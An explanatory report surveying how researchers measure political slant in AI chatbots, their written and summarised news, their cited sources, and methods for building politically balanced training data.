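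The combined ranking rated Google's Gemini 1.5 models the most slanted of 20 chatbots and one of Google's small open models the least, though all 20 are now old. Rozado also points out that cheap extra training on politically skewed text can move a model left, right or to the centre, which is evidence against Hagendorff's view that the lean is inevitable.

### Paired prompts

Anthropic's test compares how a model handles requests from opposed sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. In each pair, users with opposed politics ask for help with the same subject, such as Republican and Democratic healthcare policies. Some want a persuasive essay, and others want a story, a joke or an assessment of the evidence. A judge model, meaning a language model that scores another model's output, then applies three criteria:

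- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers are equally deep, engaged and well supported. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side's arguments.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic considers the differences among these four negligible. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%, while Grok 4 almost never refused.

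These results date from November 2025, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. Anthropic continues to check for this kind of bias, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a section on political bias and even-handedness.

The comparison between companies was not quite equal because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which tell them to behave in the ways the test rewards, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions can noticeably affect the scores. GPT-5 might have scored higher with ChatGPT's instructions.

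The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models being compared. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two judges agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But two judges can agree and both be wrong. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, their largest disagreement was over pairs in which one answer merely said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. GPT-5 sometimes passed these pairs, while Claude marked them as failures because the user hadn't received the help they asked for. This disagreement most affected the score of Llama 4, which was the lowest in the test.

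Outside Anthropic, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) have since used the same kind of grading on a larger scale. In *Clash of Languages*, they graded 12,318 pairs of texts from 11 models in 16 languages and found 14.5% of them uneven. Every model did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60 to 75% of pairs passed. Where the treatment was uneven, it favoured the side supporting the topic's policies 11.5 times as often as the side opposing them. On these three topics, the supporting side is usually the left in American politics, though the researchers don't assign it a political direction. When three judge models from different companies graded the same pairs, the share that passed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, a wider gap than between Gemini and GPT-5 in Anthropic's results. Readers therefore can't learn much from a score of 90% unless they know which model was the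 judge.

### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of how a model responds to slanted questions. The test has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five versions each: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and two with emotionally charged language. On immigration, the charged liberal version contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

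A judge model scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five axes:

- **User invalidation:** the model dismisses the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** it repeats and amplifies the user's slant.
- **Personal political expression:** it presents a political opinion as its own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** it stresses one side when several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for a one-sided answer.
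- **Political refusals:** it declines to answer without a good reason.

The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3. The older models' scores were already low, with worst cases of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions showed little bias, while answers to charged questions showed more, usually as a personal opinion, one-sided coverage or escalation.

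Charged liberal questions biased every model's answers more than charged conservative ones did. This could be because the models lean left, but OpenAI's liberal questions may also have been more provocative, and there is no scale for comparing how provocative two questions are.

OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most people aren't asking about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, for example, nearly 1% of political responses could show signs of bias and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%.

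The judge was GPT-5 thinking, which was also one of the two best-scoring models. All of the models have since been replaced. The most serious gap for news is that OpenAI left web search out of the test, since search uses separate systems to find and choose sources.

### Independent tests in the United States

In mid-2026, the Washington Post asked six models political questions and had their arguments classified as left or right. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one, according to AInauten's summary, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. Even Grok and Gab's Arya, which their makers position as conservative, leaned left more often than not.

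The newspaper limited answers to 30 words, which left little room for a second side, so some models might have looked more balanced with more space. But Gemini nearly always included both sides within the same limit, so the limit can't fully explain why other models gave one-sided answers.

Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure combines three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how many answers were biased. According to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left,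 while Grok's mostly leaned right.

### A Swedish election

Before Sweden's September election, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology ran the largest independent test of 2026. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 107 policy proposals, most of them from popular online voting guides. The team combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and social media captions, and wrote three versions of each combination: one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. The six models received 148,302 requests in total, all in Swedish.

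Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, either labelled each text a refusal or rated it on a five-step scale from entirely in favour to entirely against. The researchers turned the labels into numbers from +2 to −2 and averaged them. When asked about a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 11 texts entirely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. Its score was (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) ÷ 74 = −0.46, while the other five models averaged +0.83.

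Given neutral requests, OpenAI's model mostly wrote balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on only 9, and on 50 it mostly wrote texts that were entirely in favour. The proposals included both "lower taxes" and "increase the tax on petrol and diesel", so being in favour isn't a political lean here. No model wrote mostly negative texts on any proposal. The wording of the requests probably contributed, since one "neutral" request was for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

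The other models' answers on gender suggest the same. On average, they favoured a third legal gender and, almost equally, the conservative proposal to repeal Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79). They seem to have agreed with whichever proposal they were given. Grok opposed a third legal gender and strongly supported the repeal (+1.92), so its answers were consistently conservative. It was also more conservative than the others on migration and crime, for example on deporting people for minor offences.

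Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents the result as a lack of support for any party. The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, though the centre-right Moderates were almost as close to Grok. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

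The distances to the parties are a weak measure of political lean. The voting guides score each party −2, −1, +1 or +2 on every proposal, never 0. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, so its closest party would be the one with the fewest strong positions, whatever its politics. This may partly explain why every model's closest party was a large mainstream one.

The researchers had also not finished checking the automatic labels against human judgement when they published. Each request was made without any earlier conversation, whereas a regular user's past conversations may influence the answer. Still, the results are a useful contrast with an earlier American study that used the same method. Bruinsma and colleagues report that every model in that study leaned towards the Democrats, so the same models may look left-leaning in one country and moderate in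 another.

### The language of the prompt

A model can also change its position when a user asks the same thing in another language. To measure this without a left-right scale, Amayuelas and colleagues had each model write supporting, opposing and neutral texts on 14 topics in 16 languages. They used software to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each model, topic and language, they then trained a simple classifier to distinguish supporting texts from opposing ones, and used it to place the neutral texts between the two. They call this position the neutral point. If a model's neutral texts about immigration are more like its supporting texts in Thai than in English, its neutral point differs between the two languages.

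Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%, so switching languages changed the results more than switching to another company's model. The shift between languages differed by topic, so no language was simply further to one side, and a developer can't correct for the shift by adding a fixed amount for each language.

But only 12% of the variation was systematic. The other 88% was within a single model, topic and language, mostly because the ten requests were worded differently. A single answer is therefore a poor guide to a model's position, as Debevc and colleagues also found with the Political Compass.

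Some of the language effect could come from the translations, because the researchers used only one per language. To estimate this, they compared neutral requests that differed in a single expression, such as "about" or "regarding". Changing the expression moved the neutral point by 0.16 units on average, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change of model, so translation probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The method doesn't show whether a neutral text is accurate or which party would like it.

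### Why the scores disagree

Suppose a model writes equally excellent essays for and against a citizenship question in the census, so it passes the paired test. Then a user asks in one sentence whether the question is a good idea, and the model replies that it would frighten immigrants and distort the count. The reply gives only one side's arguments, so the model fails the Washington Post's test. Both results are correct, because the paired test measures whether the model helps both sides equally well, while the Post's test measures which arguments it offers when nobody has asked for a side.

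Anthropic's own results show the same contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, but only 35% of its responses acknowledged opposing views. Leaving out opposing views is fine in a persuasive essay, where the user wants one side, but would usually be a fault in a news summary.

Grok's results vary even more. It scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, leaned left in the Washington Post's, leaned right in Forum AI's and was the most conservative of the six models on several Swedish issues. Some of this variation may be due to updates, since the tests used different versions. But a model can also help both sides equally, give left-leaning answers to short questions and still be more conservative than its competitors on migration. A chart of positions also can't capture tone, since a model may cover both sides and still describe one with more sympathy.

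| Instrument | What it measures | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | The position a model states when it must choose an option | Random answers look centrist, and the wording moves the result |
| Partisan phrases | Similarity to each party's vocabulary | Facts left out; everyday words can count as partisan |
| Paired prompts | Whether opposed requests get equally good help | Slant in answers to people who haven't taken a side |
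| OpenAI's five axes | Opinion, coverage, tone and refusals when questions are slanted | Choice of sources in web search |
| The Washington Post's short answers | Which side's arguments come first to the model | What it would add with more space |
| Swedish writing tasks | Support for a policy in texts that users might request | Going along with any proposal |
| Neutral point | Whether "neutral" text shifts between languages | Which political side benefits |

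Perceived slant is a separate quantity. Harrison (2025) describes a study in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models.

A developer should choose the test that fits its definition of neutral. Paired prompts can test a rule of equal treatment, and OpenAI's axis for personal opinions can test a rule against expressing them. Most of these tests don't score whether claims are true, so they can't check a rule that weights claims by evidence. Forum AI's accuracy check comes closest to doing that.

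Developers have since replaced nearly all of the models with these scores, so the scores are now better evidence about the tests than about current chatbots. The tests also provide little evidence about how models summarise articles, because most of the tests include no articles.

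## Measuring slant in the news that models write and cite

Researchers have also had models write news articles and summarise existing ones, and have recorded which outlets chatbots cite in answers about current events. The results don't always match a model's stated preferences. In one experiment, GPT-4o almost always preferred left-leaning statements to right-leaning ones, but nearly half of the news articles it then wrote leaned right.

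### Articles written from interviews

Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, ran that experiment with seven models and 31 mostly American political topics. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite pairs of opposing left- and right-leaning statements as interview remarks. For each article, a model received ten remarks from people with names such as Alex and Julia. The left-right split varied from 1:9 to 9:1, and the remarks were either all blunt or all indirect. Each model wrote 1,550 articles, for a total of 10,850.

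GPT-4o used each article's headline, quotations and narrative to label it left, neutral or right. In a check on 150 articles, its labels almost always matched those of two human graders, but all 150 were about immigration and came from one model.

When five people spoke for each side, on average only 11% of the articles were neutral. The share ranged from 6.5% for a small version of DeepSeek's R1 to 23.9% for Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. Most models wrote more left-leaning than right-leaning articles from these balanced sets.

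The instructions probably explain some of the shortage of neutral articles. They described the model as a journalist who was free to take any position and had no duty to be neutral, while most newsrooms would ask a reporter to be neutral. Yoo and Shin argue that the slant comes from the models themselves, because the articles did not divide evenly into left, neutral and right. But instructions that discouraged neutral articles would also produce an uneven split, so the 11% is a poor guide to what a model would do when told to be neutral.

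Comparing the two sides is more informative, because the same instructions applied to both. Yoo and Shin calculated how often a model wrote a left-leaning article when the left was in the minority in a set, and subtracted how often it wrote a right-leaning article when the right was. A model that treated the sides alike would score 0. The DeepSeek model scored 0.25, so it sided with a left-wing minority 25 percentage points more often than with a right-wing one. GPT-3.5 scored 0.16 and Mistral Small 0.07. GPT-4o and two models from Alibaba's Qwen family showed no significant difference.

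These scores are hard to predict from a model's stated preferences. Before the writing task, the models had to choose one statement from each pair. GPT-4o chose the left-leaning one 98% of the time, yet it did not favour a left-wing minority, and 47% of its articles leaned right. Mistral Small split its choices almost evenly but favoured a left-wing minority.

The most serious finding for a newsroom is that every model reversed the speaker's position in 33 to 38% of its quotations, despite instructions not to distort what people had said. A person who opposed a policy in the interview could appear in the article as a supporter. In the DeepSeek model's articles, 67% of the reversals turned a right-leaning speaker into a left-leaning one, compared with 56% for GPT-3.5 and 52% for GPT-4o. Every model reversed blunt remarks more often than indirect ones.

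All seven models are old, and newer ones may quote more accurately. False quotations are also easier to catch than a slanted choice of facts, because an editor or a simple program can check each quotation against the transcript.

### Generated articles beside real ones

A generated article may lean left because of the event it describes, and a human reporter's account of the same event might lean left too. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, accounted for this by pairing each generated article with a real one. They took 2,100 articles by journalists, 300 in each of seven categories, along with the short summaries that journalists and editors had written for them. Nine models then wrote three 250-word articles from each summary, one with no political instruction, one in a left-wing style and one in a right-wing style, for a total of 56,700 articles.

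Software estimated the probability that each article leaned right and subtracted the probability that it leaned left. The researchers then subtracted the real article's score from the generated one's. For example, if the real article scores 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10 and the generated one scores 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20, the shift is −0.30, a move to the left. If the software tends to rate everything too far left, the error largely cancels out because it affects both scores.

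Most post-trained models shifted to the left even without a political instruction, and GPT-4 shifted the most. When the researchers asked for a right-wing article, most models wrote a centrist one instead. Models with only pretraining stayed closer to the centre, which fits Hagendorff's view that the lean enters during post-training. But these models also largely ignored requests for left-wing and right-wing articles, so they may just have been bad at writing recognisably political text.

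The average shift was to the left in every category, including sport, which Trhlik and Stenetorp added as a control because it usually has little to do with politics. Some of the shift may therefore come from how the software scores the models' writing style, in which case the real political shift is smaller than the measured one.

As a second check, five language models labelled the articles, and the overall pattern was the same. But these models were biased too. Meta's Llama 2-Chat was especially likely to label articles right-wing, most of all the ones it had written. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) also found that eight models favoured Democratic positions in articles they had generated, but in that study each model assessed its own articles.

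### Summaries of a single article

A model has less freedom when it summarises an existing article. In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) collected 20,344 articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights through Google News. Four models summarised each article three times, once with a pro-Democratic slant, once with a pro-Republican slant, and once with no political instruction (the default). The researchers wanted to know which slanted version the default summaries resembled more.

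The Polarization Index is the accuracy of one classifier minus the accuracy of another. The first is trained to tell default summaries from pro-Democratic ones, and the second to tell default summaries from pro-Republican ones. A classifier can only guess when two sets of texts are almost the same, so it is right about half the time, and it is right more often the more the sets differ. If the classifiers are right 56% and 61% of the time, for example, the index is −5 points, and the default summaries are closer to the pro-Democratic ones.

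The average index was −2.8 points. Meta's LLaMA averaged −4.9, Google's PaLM 2 −4.0, Mistral −2.5 and Vicuna almost exactly 0. The most extreme result was −9.5, for PaLM 2 on guns.

A negative index can have causes other than the model's politics. If more of the 20,344 articles leaned left than right, faithful summaries would tend to resemble the Democratic version. The index would also be negative if a model wrote mild pro-Democratic summaries and exaggerated pro-Republican ones, because exaggeration makes a text easy to recognise. The slanted summaries were also often barely slanted. On average, the classifiers were right only 55% of the time for the Democratic versions and 58% for the Republican ones, not much better than guessing. Three of the four models were small even for 2024, and all four are now obsolete.

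*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reduces slant in the source material by using 1,018 reports from centre outlets. Four models wrote "neutral" summaries of these reports, and the researchers compared each summary with left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same event. The summaries had no consistent lean. Those that closely resembled both sides' coverage tended to be nearer to the right's, while those that moderately resembled both tended to be nearer to the left's.

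The best evidence on recent products comes from Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. In February and March 2026, they used the built-in summary features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet to summarise 13,777 political articles. The articles came from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. GPT-5.2 rated the articles and their 41,331 summaries on a five-point scale from very left to very right, and separately rated their stance towards each party.

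The browsers rarely added slant, and 95% of neutral articles got neutral summaries. They reduced slant for only 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. The table gives the share of articles whose summary was more neutral than the original.

| Browser | Left-leaning articles | Right-leaning articles | Articles favouring Republicans | Articles hostile to Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
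| Edge | 34% | 53% | 53% | 24% |
| Chrome | 30% | 28% | 40% | 24% |
| Comet | 21% | 19% | 31% | 20% |

All three browsers toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. They toned down praise and criticism of Democrats at similar rates, 35% and 33%. Xia and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may reflect how articles express these stances rather than a bias in the browsers. For example, a summary can drop an admiring adjective more easily than the news that a politician faces charges.

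Whatever the cause, the asymmetry affects what readers see. The sample had 4,203 articles hostile to Republicans and 2,136 hostile to Democrats, a ratio of 2.0 to one. The browsers' summaries preserved the hostility in 77% of the first group and 67% of the second, which raises the ratio to about 2.3 to one. The second ratio leaves out the few neutral articles whose summaries gained a stance. So a summariser can shift the overall balance of criticism even if it makes most individual articles no more slanted.

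GPT-5.2 judged slant from a text's framing, tone and evaluative language, so its ratings also miss much of the informational bias. In a check on 25 articles and their summaries, it agreed with human raters on ideological slant 80% of the time.

These tests all use one article at a time. Summaries of several articles can go wrong in other ways. For example, *When Bigger Isn't Better* found that they can under-represent the centre even when the sources are balanced.

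### What chatbots search for and cite

After the US midterm elections, the newsletter Free Systems published *Inside AI's election news diet*, a study of how chatbots find their sources (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026). On each of the 18 days before the vote, the researchers asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races. They collected more than 15,750 answers and recorded what the models searched for, which pages they found and which ones they cited.

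The models' searches differed from the start. Claude looked for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini did roughly the opposite, while Grok searched for the candidates, the issues and how to vote. Readers were therefore more likely to get an answer about who was winning from Claude, and about what the candidates wanted to do from GPT. The choice of what to search for determines which facts a model has when it writes, even though searching for polls or positions isn't partisan in itself.

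The citations differed even more. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to candidates' campaign sites. More than half of Claude's were to news outlets, and Claude almost never cited government or campaign sites. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on outcomes, more often than any site that averages polls.

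Campaign sites are an accurate source for a candidate's promises, but they are also advertising. An answer that relies on them can be fair if it uses both candidates' sites equally. But if one candidate publishes detailed plans and the other only a slogan, the first will probably get a fuller and more flattering description.

GPT also cited the Associated Press more than any other news outlet, while Claude most often cited Yahoo, Gemini PBS and Grok the New York Times. Grok's result is surprising because it was the most conservative of the six models on several issues in the Swedish test. This suggests that the political lean of a model's answers doesn't reliably predict which outlets it cites.

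These preferences would be hard to convert into a slant score. Raters disagree about the Associated Press, so GPT's score would depend heavily on whose ratings the researcher used. Yahoo republishes articles from many other outlets, so a single rating for Yahoo would not account for which outlet wrote each story.

Some citations are odd regardless of how the source is rated. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state-run tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has. ChatGPT cited the Russian state outlet RT on why the American left criticises Donald Trump. More than 45% of the answers cited at least one commercial source, such as a retailer or an investment bank.

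A model may also treat an article differently because of the outlet's name on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models consistently associate outlets with their known political leanings, and examined how this affects tasks such as summarising news. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied political bias in the citations that models generate and found that the outlet mattered more than what the article said. A developer can test for this by giving a model the same article under different outlets' names.

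### Partisan sites that pose as local news

An outlet's name is a poor guide to its slant when its owners chose the name to mislead. Political groups in the United States run websites that look like local newspapers. Two such sites, The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator, covered the state's close Senate race in 2026. A real local newspaper, the Juneau Independent, traced the Navigator to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, and The Alaska Independent to American Independent Media. It also had to explain that it had no connection with The Alaska Independent, which had registered its web address only that May.

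NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether chatbots pass on material from partisan sites, and its analysts published the audit in Politico in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), they gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site, and only one identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7%, a partisan site was the only source named in the text itself.

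ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8%, and Grok the lowest, at 29.2%. The 168 answers came from seven chatbots, about 24 each, so these rates correspond to 17 answers and 7. The gap suggests a real difference between the two, but there are too few answers to rank the chatbots in between. The prompts also involved the sites under test, so the 48.2% doesn't show how often an ordinary election question leads to such a site.

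Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period. A search system with no political preference could produce this gap by finding more pages from one side, and a political group could increase its share of the answers by publishing more. The two figures add up to exactly 48.2%, which implies that no answer cited sites from both sides for readers to compare.

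NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. This interest could have affected its choice of prompts and sites, which could make the problem look more common than it is. It is less of a concern for the counts, because anyone can check whether an answer discloses who runs a site. The audit did not measure whether readers believed the answers or voted differently because of them.

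### How a neutral model produces slanted news

Suppose a model gets a perfect score for even-handedness on paired prompts, and a reader asks it about a Senate race. Its search returns four articles, three of them from a site run by one candidate's allies. These accurately report that the opponent missed votes, took money from an unpopular industry and changed position on a tax. The fourth is a short news agency report on the polls. The model removes the loaded words and writes a calm summary with three facts against the opponent and none against the other candidate.

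The model has expressed no opinion and made nothing up, and it might have written an equally damaging summary about the other candidate if given the other side's articles. The paired test could not detect slant that comes from the source material, because it included no articles.

Better summarising can't fully solve this, because a faithful summary keeps its source's choice of facts. Accuracy scores can even penalise a summary for correcting slant. Xia and colleagues counted each sentence of a summary as accurate only if the original article supported it. On average, 83% of sentences passed, 2.5% contradicted the article, and the article neither supported nor contradicted the rest. Many of those remaining sentences added background that tended to be true. A browser that added an important fact missing from a partisan article would have lowered its own accuracy score.

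A developer therefore has to test the whole system, not only the model. One method is to keep the question and the model fixed and change only the articles, much as Yoo and Shin changed the balance of interviews. If the summary's slant changes with the articles, the developer needs to change how the system selects and ranks its sources. If the slant stays the same, the model's training is the more likely cause.

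## Building training data from across the left-right spectrum

If a model's summaries slant the same way whatever articles it receives, the developer can try training it further on news from across the left-right spectrum, in chosen proportions. Training text can shift a model's politics, but the size of the effect varies widely, and the result depends on how the developer classifies articles as left or right.

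### Evidence that data shapes a model's lean

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that varied only the training text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two small language models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size. Three contained left, centre and right news, sorted by AllSides' ratings. The other three contained posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit forums, with hateful posts removed. The researchers then gave each model the Political Compass test.

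Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right, but most of the shifts were small. The clearest exception was RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 (mildly authoritarian) to −3.03 (mildly libertarian) after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. News moved RoBERTa by an average of only 0.64 points on the social axis and 0.90 on the economic one. Debevc and colleagues later found that changing only the language of the test often moved newer models by nearly as much, so some of the effect of news may be noise. Longer training on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa to the extremes.

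The extra training also affected other tasks. Feng and colleagues turned five versions of RoBERTa into detectors of hate speech and misinformation. The left-leaning versions were stricter about misinformation from right-leaning media and more lenient towards outlets such as CNN, while the right-leaning versions did the opposite. The pattern was less consistent for hate speech. The left-leaning versions were better at detecting attacks on Black and LGBTQ+ people, usually by a point or two. Among the four partisan versions, the right-leaning one trained on news was the best at detecting attacks on men, and the right-leaning one trained on Reddit was the worst.

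Developers of large models rarely sort their pretraining text by politics. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every collection they examined. The makers of the four pretraining collections had filtered them differently, but the positions expressed in them on eight policy issues still correlated at 0.96 on average. A developer therefore can't expect to remove the lean by switching to another standard collection of web pages.

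### Perplexity

Researchers can also look for gaps in a model's training without prompting it for opinions, by measuring its perplexity, or how poorly it predicts a text. If the model gives a text t of L tokens (words or parts of words) the probability P(t), the perplexity is 2^(−log₂ P(t) / L). Suppose a sentence has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, each based on the tokens before it. The product is 1/256, so −log₂ P(t) is 8, or 2 per token, and the perplexity is 2² = 4. This is the same perplexity the model would have if it treated four tokens as equally likely at each step.

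Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, applied perplexity and related measures to party manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. They tested five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, each before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. For the manifestos, they chose texts of similar length from each party, because longer texts are easier for models to predict. They ranked five party families in each of ten languages, giving 0 points to the family whose texts the model predicted worst and 4 to the one it predicted best. A model that treated all party families alike would average 2 points for each.

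Nationalist and radical-right parties averaged between 0.4 and 0.8 points, depending on the model, and social democrats between 3.0 and 3.3. But conservatives came second in most models, with 2.4 to 3.1, ahead of liberals and the parties to the left of the social democrats. The models were therefore more familiar with large mainstream parties than with the left in general. Speeches from the European Parliament gave a similar result. Those by the main centre-left and centre-right groups had the lowest perplexity, and those by the Greens had nearly as high a perplexity as those by members without a group, many of them from the far right. The exception was one Eurosceptic group on the right, whose speeches were almost as predictable as those of the two main groups.

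Instruction tuning barely changed the order of the groups, which suggests that the gaps come from pretraining. But the test can't show where a model's opinions come from, because post-training could change what a model recommends without changing which texts it predicts well. Lerner and Yvon also had no access to the training data, and a party's texts may be hard to predict because their style is unusual. The gaps matter because the models tended to translate the speeches of high-perplexity groups less well. Model-written summaries might also reproduce those groups' arguments less faithfully, though Lerner and Yvon did not test this.

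### The procedure

A developer who wants to correct such gaps would typically follow six steps:

1. Collect articles from many outlets on the same topics and from the same period. The period matters because Feng and colleagues found that text from after Donald Trump's first inauguration generally moved models further from the centre than earlier text did.
2. Label the political slant of each article.
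3. Remove duplicates, including reprints of agency reports, and text that identifies the publisher, such as bylines and newsletter notices.
4. Weight the articles, so that each group has the intended share.
5. Train the model on the result, either as further pretraining or as examples in post-training.
6. Measure the original and the retrained model with the same tests, including articles that both write from the same new sources.

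If the labels from the second step are wrong, the developer will balance the data incorrectly, and a test that uses the same labels won't reveal the mistake.

### Outlet ratings

The cheapest way to label an article's political leaning is to use its outlet's rating. AllSides rates outlets as left, lean left, centre, lean right or right. It combines blind surveys, in which people judge articles without knowing the source, with editorial reviews, outside research and readers' feedback. A developer can apply each outlet's rating to all of its articles, and so label a million articles for almost no money.

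An outlet's political rating doesn't fit every article, because one outlet publishes many kinds. *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Wall Street Journal, whose coverage can look neutral overall but lean Republican on immigration and slightly Democratic on the environment and reproductive rights. An outlet rating also gives an agency-style report the same label as an angry opinion column from the same outlet.

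Estimates of how often an article is mislabeled when it is given its outlet's label vary widely. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, each individually labeled by AllSides. Only 3.1% of these labels differed from the outlet's. Ceron and colleagues used a dataset of 4,434 articles from the 94 most-visited American news outlets. Two experts had read and rated each article, and a third person had settled disagreements. About 60% of the articles were neutral, but to count by outlet, Ceron and colleagues had to put each outlet on one side, and they classed 74 as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning. If each article were given its outlet's label, most would be mislabeled.

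The two datasets differ in how their makers chose the articles. AllSides picks articles to show how the left, centre and right cover a story, so it probably favours articles that are typical of their outlets. A developer who downloads everything an outlet publishes will get a mixture more like the second dataset, and should expect an error rate far above 3%.

### Classifiers that recognise the publisher

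Developers could train a classifier on a sample of labelled articles and have it label the rest. Baly and colleagues tried this with BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. When BERT had seen other articles from the same outlets during training, it labelled 79.8% of the test articles correctly. When the test outlets were new to it, accuracy fell to 36.8%, below the 41.7% it would have scored by always choosing the most common label. In a separate test, BERT correctly identified which of 73 outlets had published an article 80% of the time. It had apparently learned to identify the outlet and label the article by that outlet's politics.

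To discourage this, Baly and colleagues trained the classifier on sets of three articles. The first two had the same political label but came from different outlets, while the third came from the first article's outlet but had a different label. The classifier turns each article into a list of numbers, and the training penalises it by

max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0)

where D is the distance between two articles, a is the first article, p the second and n the third, and ε is a small margin. If the political match is 0.9 away, the same-outlet article is 0.4 away and the margin is 0.2, the penalty is 0.7. It reaches zero only when the political match is closer by at least the margin.

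This raised accuracy on unfamiliar outlets to 51.4%. The method needs pairs of articles from the same outlet with different labels, so it depends heavily on the 3% of articles whose labels differed from their outlet's rating. Baly and colleagues reached 72.0% by adding information from the Twitter profiles of each outlet's followers. But those profiles alone gave 62.7% without any article text, so much of that gain comes from what is effectively another outlet rating.

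*Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* (Chun, Choi and Kwon, 2025) examined 27,327 of Baly and colleagues' articles and found that such classifiers pick up on phrases and habits that reveal the publisher but have little to do with politics. Some Politico articles contain "You can unsubscribe at any time", Fox News often uses double dashes, and USA Today tends to open with the name of a city. When the researchers added a single revealing sentence or phrase to the start of articles from other outlets, the most effective additions made BERT change its political label in 62% of cases on average. Most additions had less effect, so the figure shows that the classifier can be misled easily but doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

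They also built a classifier that looks for sentences that predict an article's politics but not its publisher. Adding sentences to an article rarely changed the label this classifier gave it, but its accuracy was only about 65%, compared with about 80% for ordinary classifiers. Part of this gap may come from the test itself, because the correct labels almost always match the outlet's rating. A classifier that correctly recognises a neutral report in a left-leaning newspaper may therefore be marked wrong.

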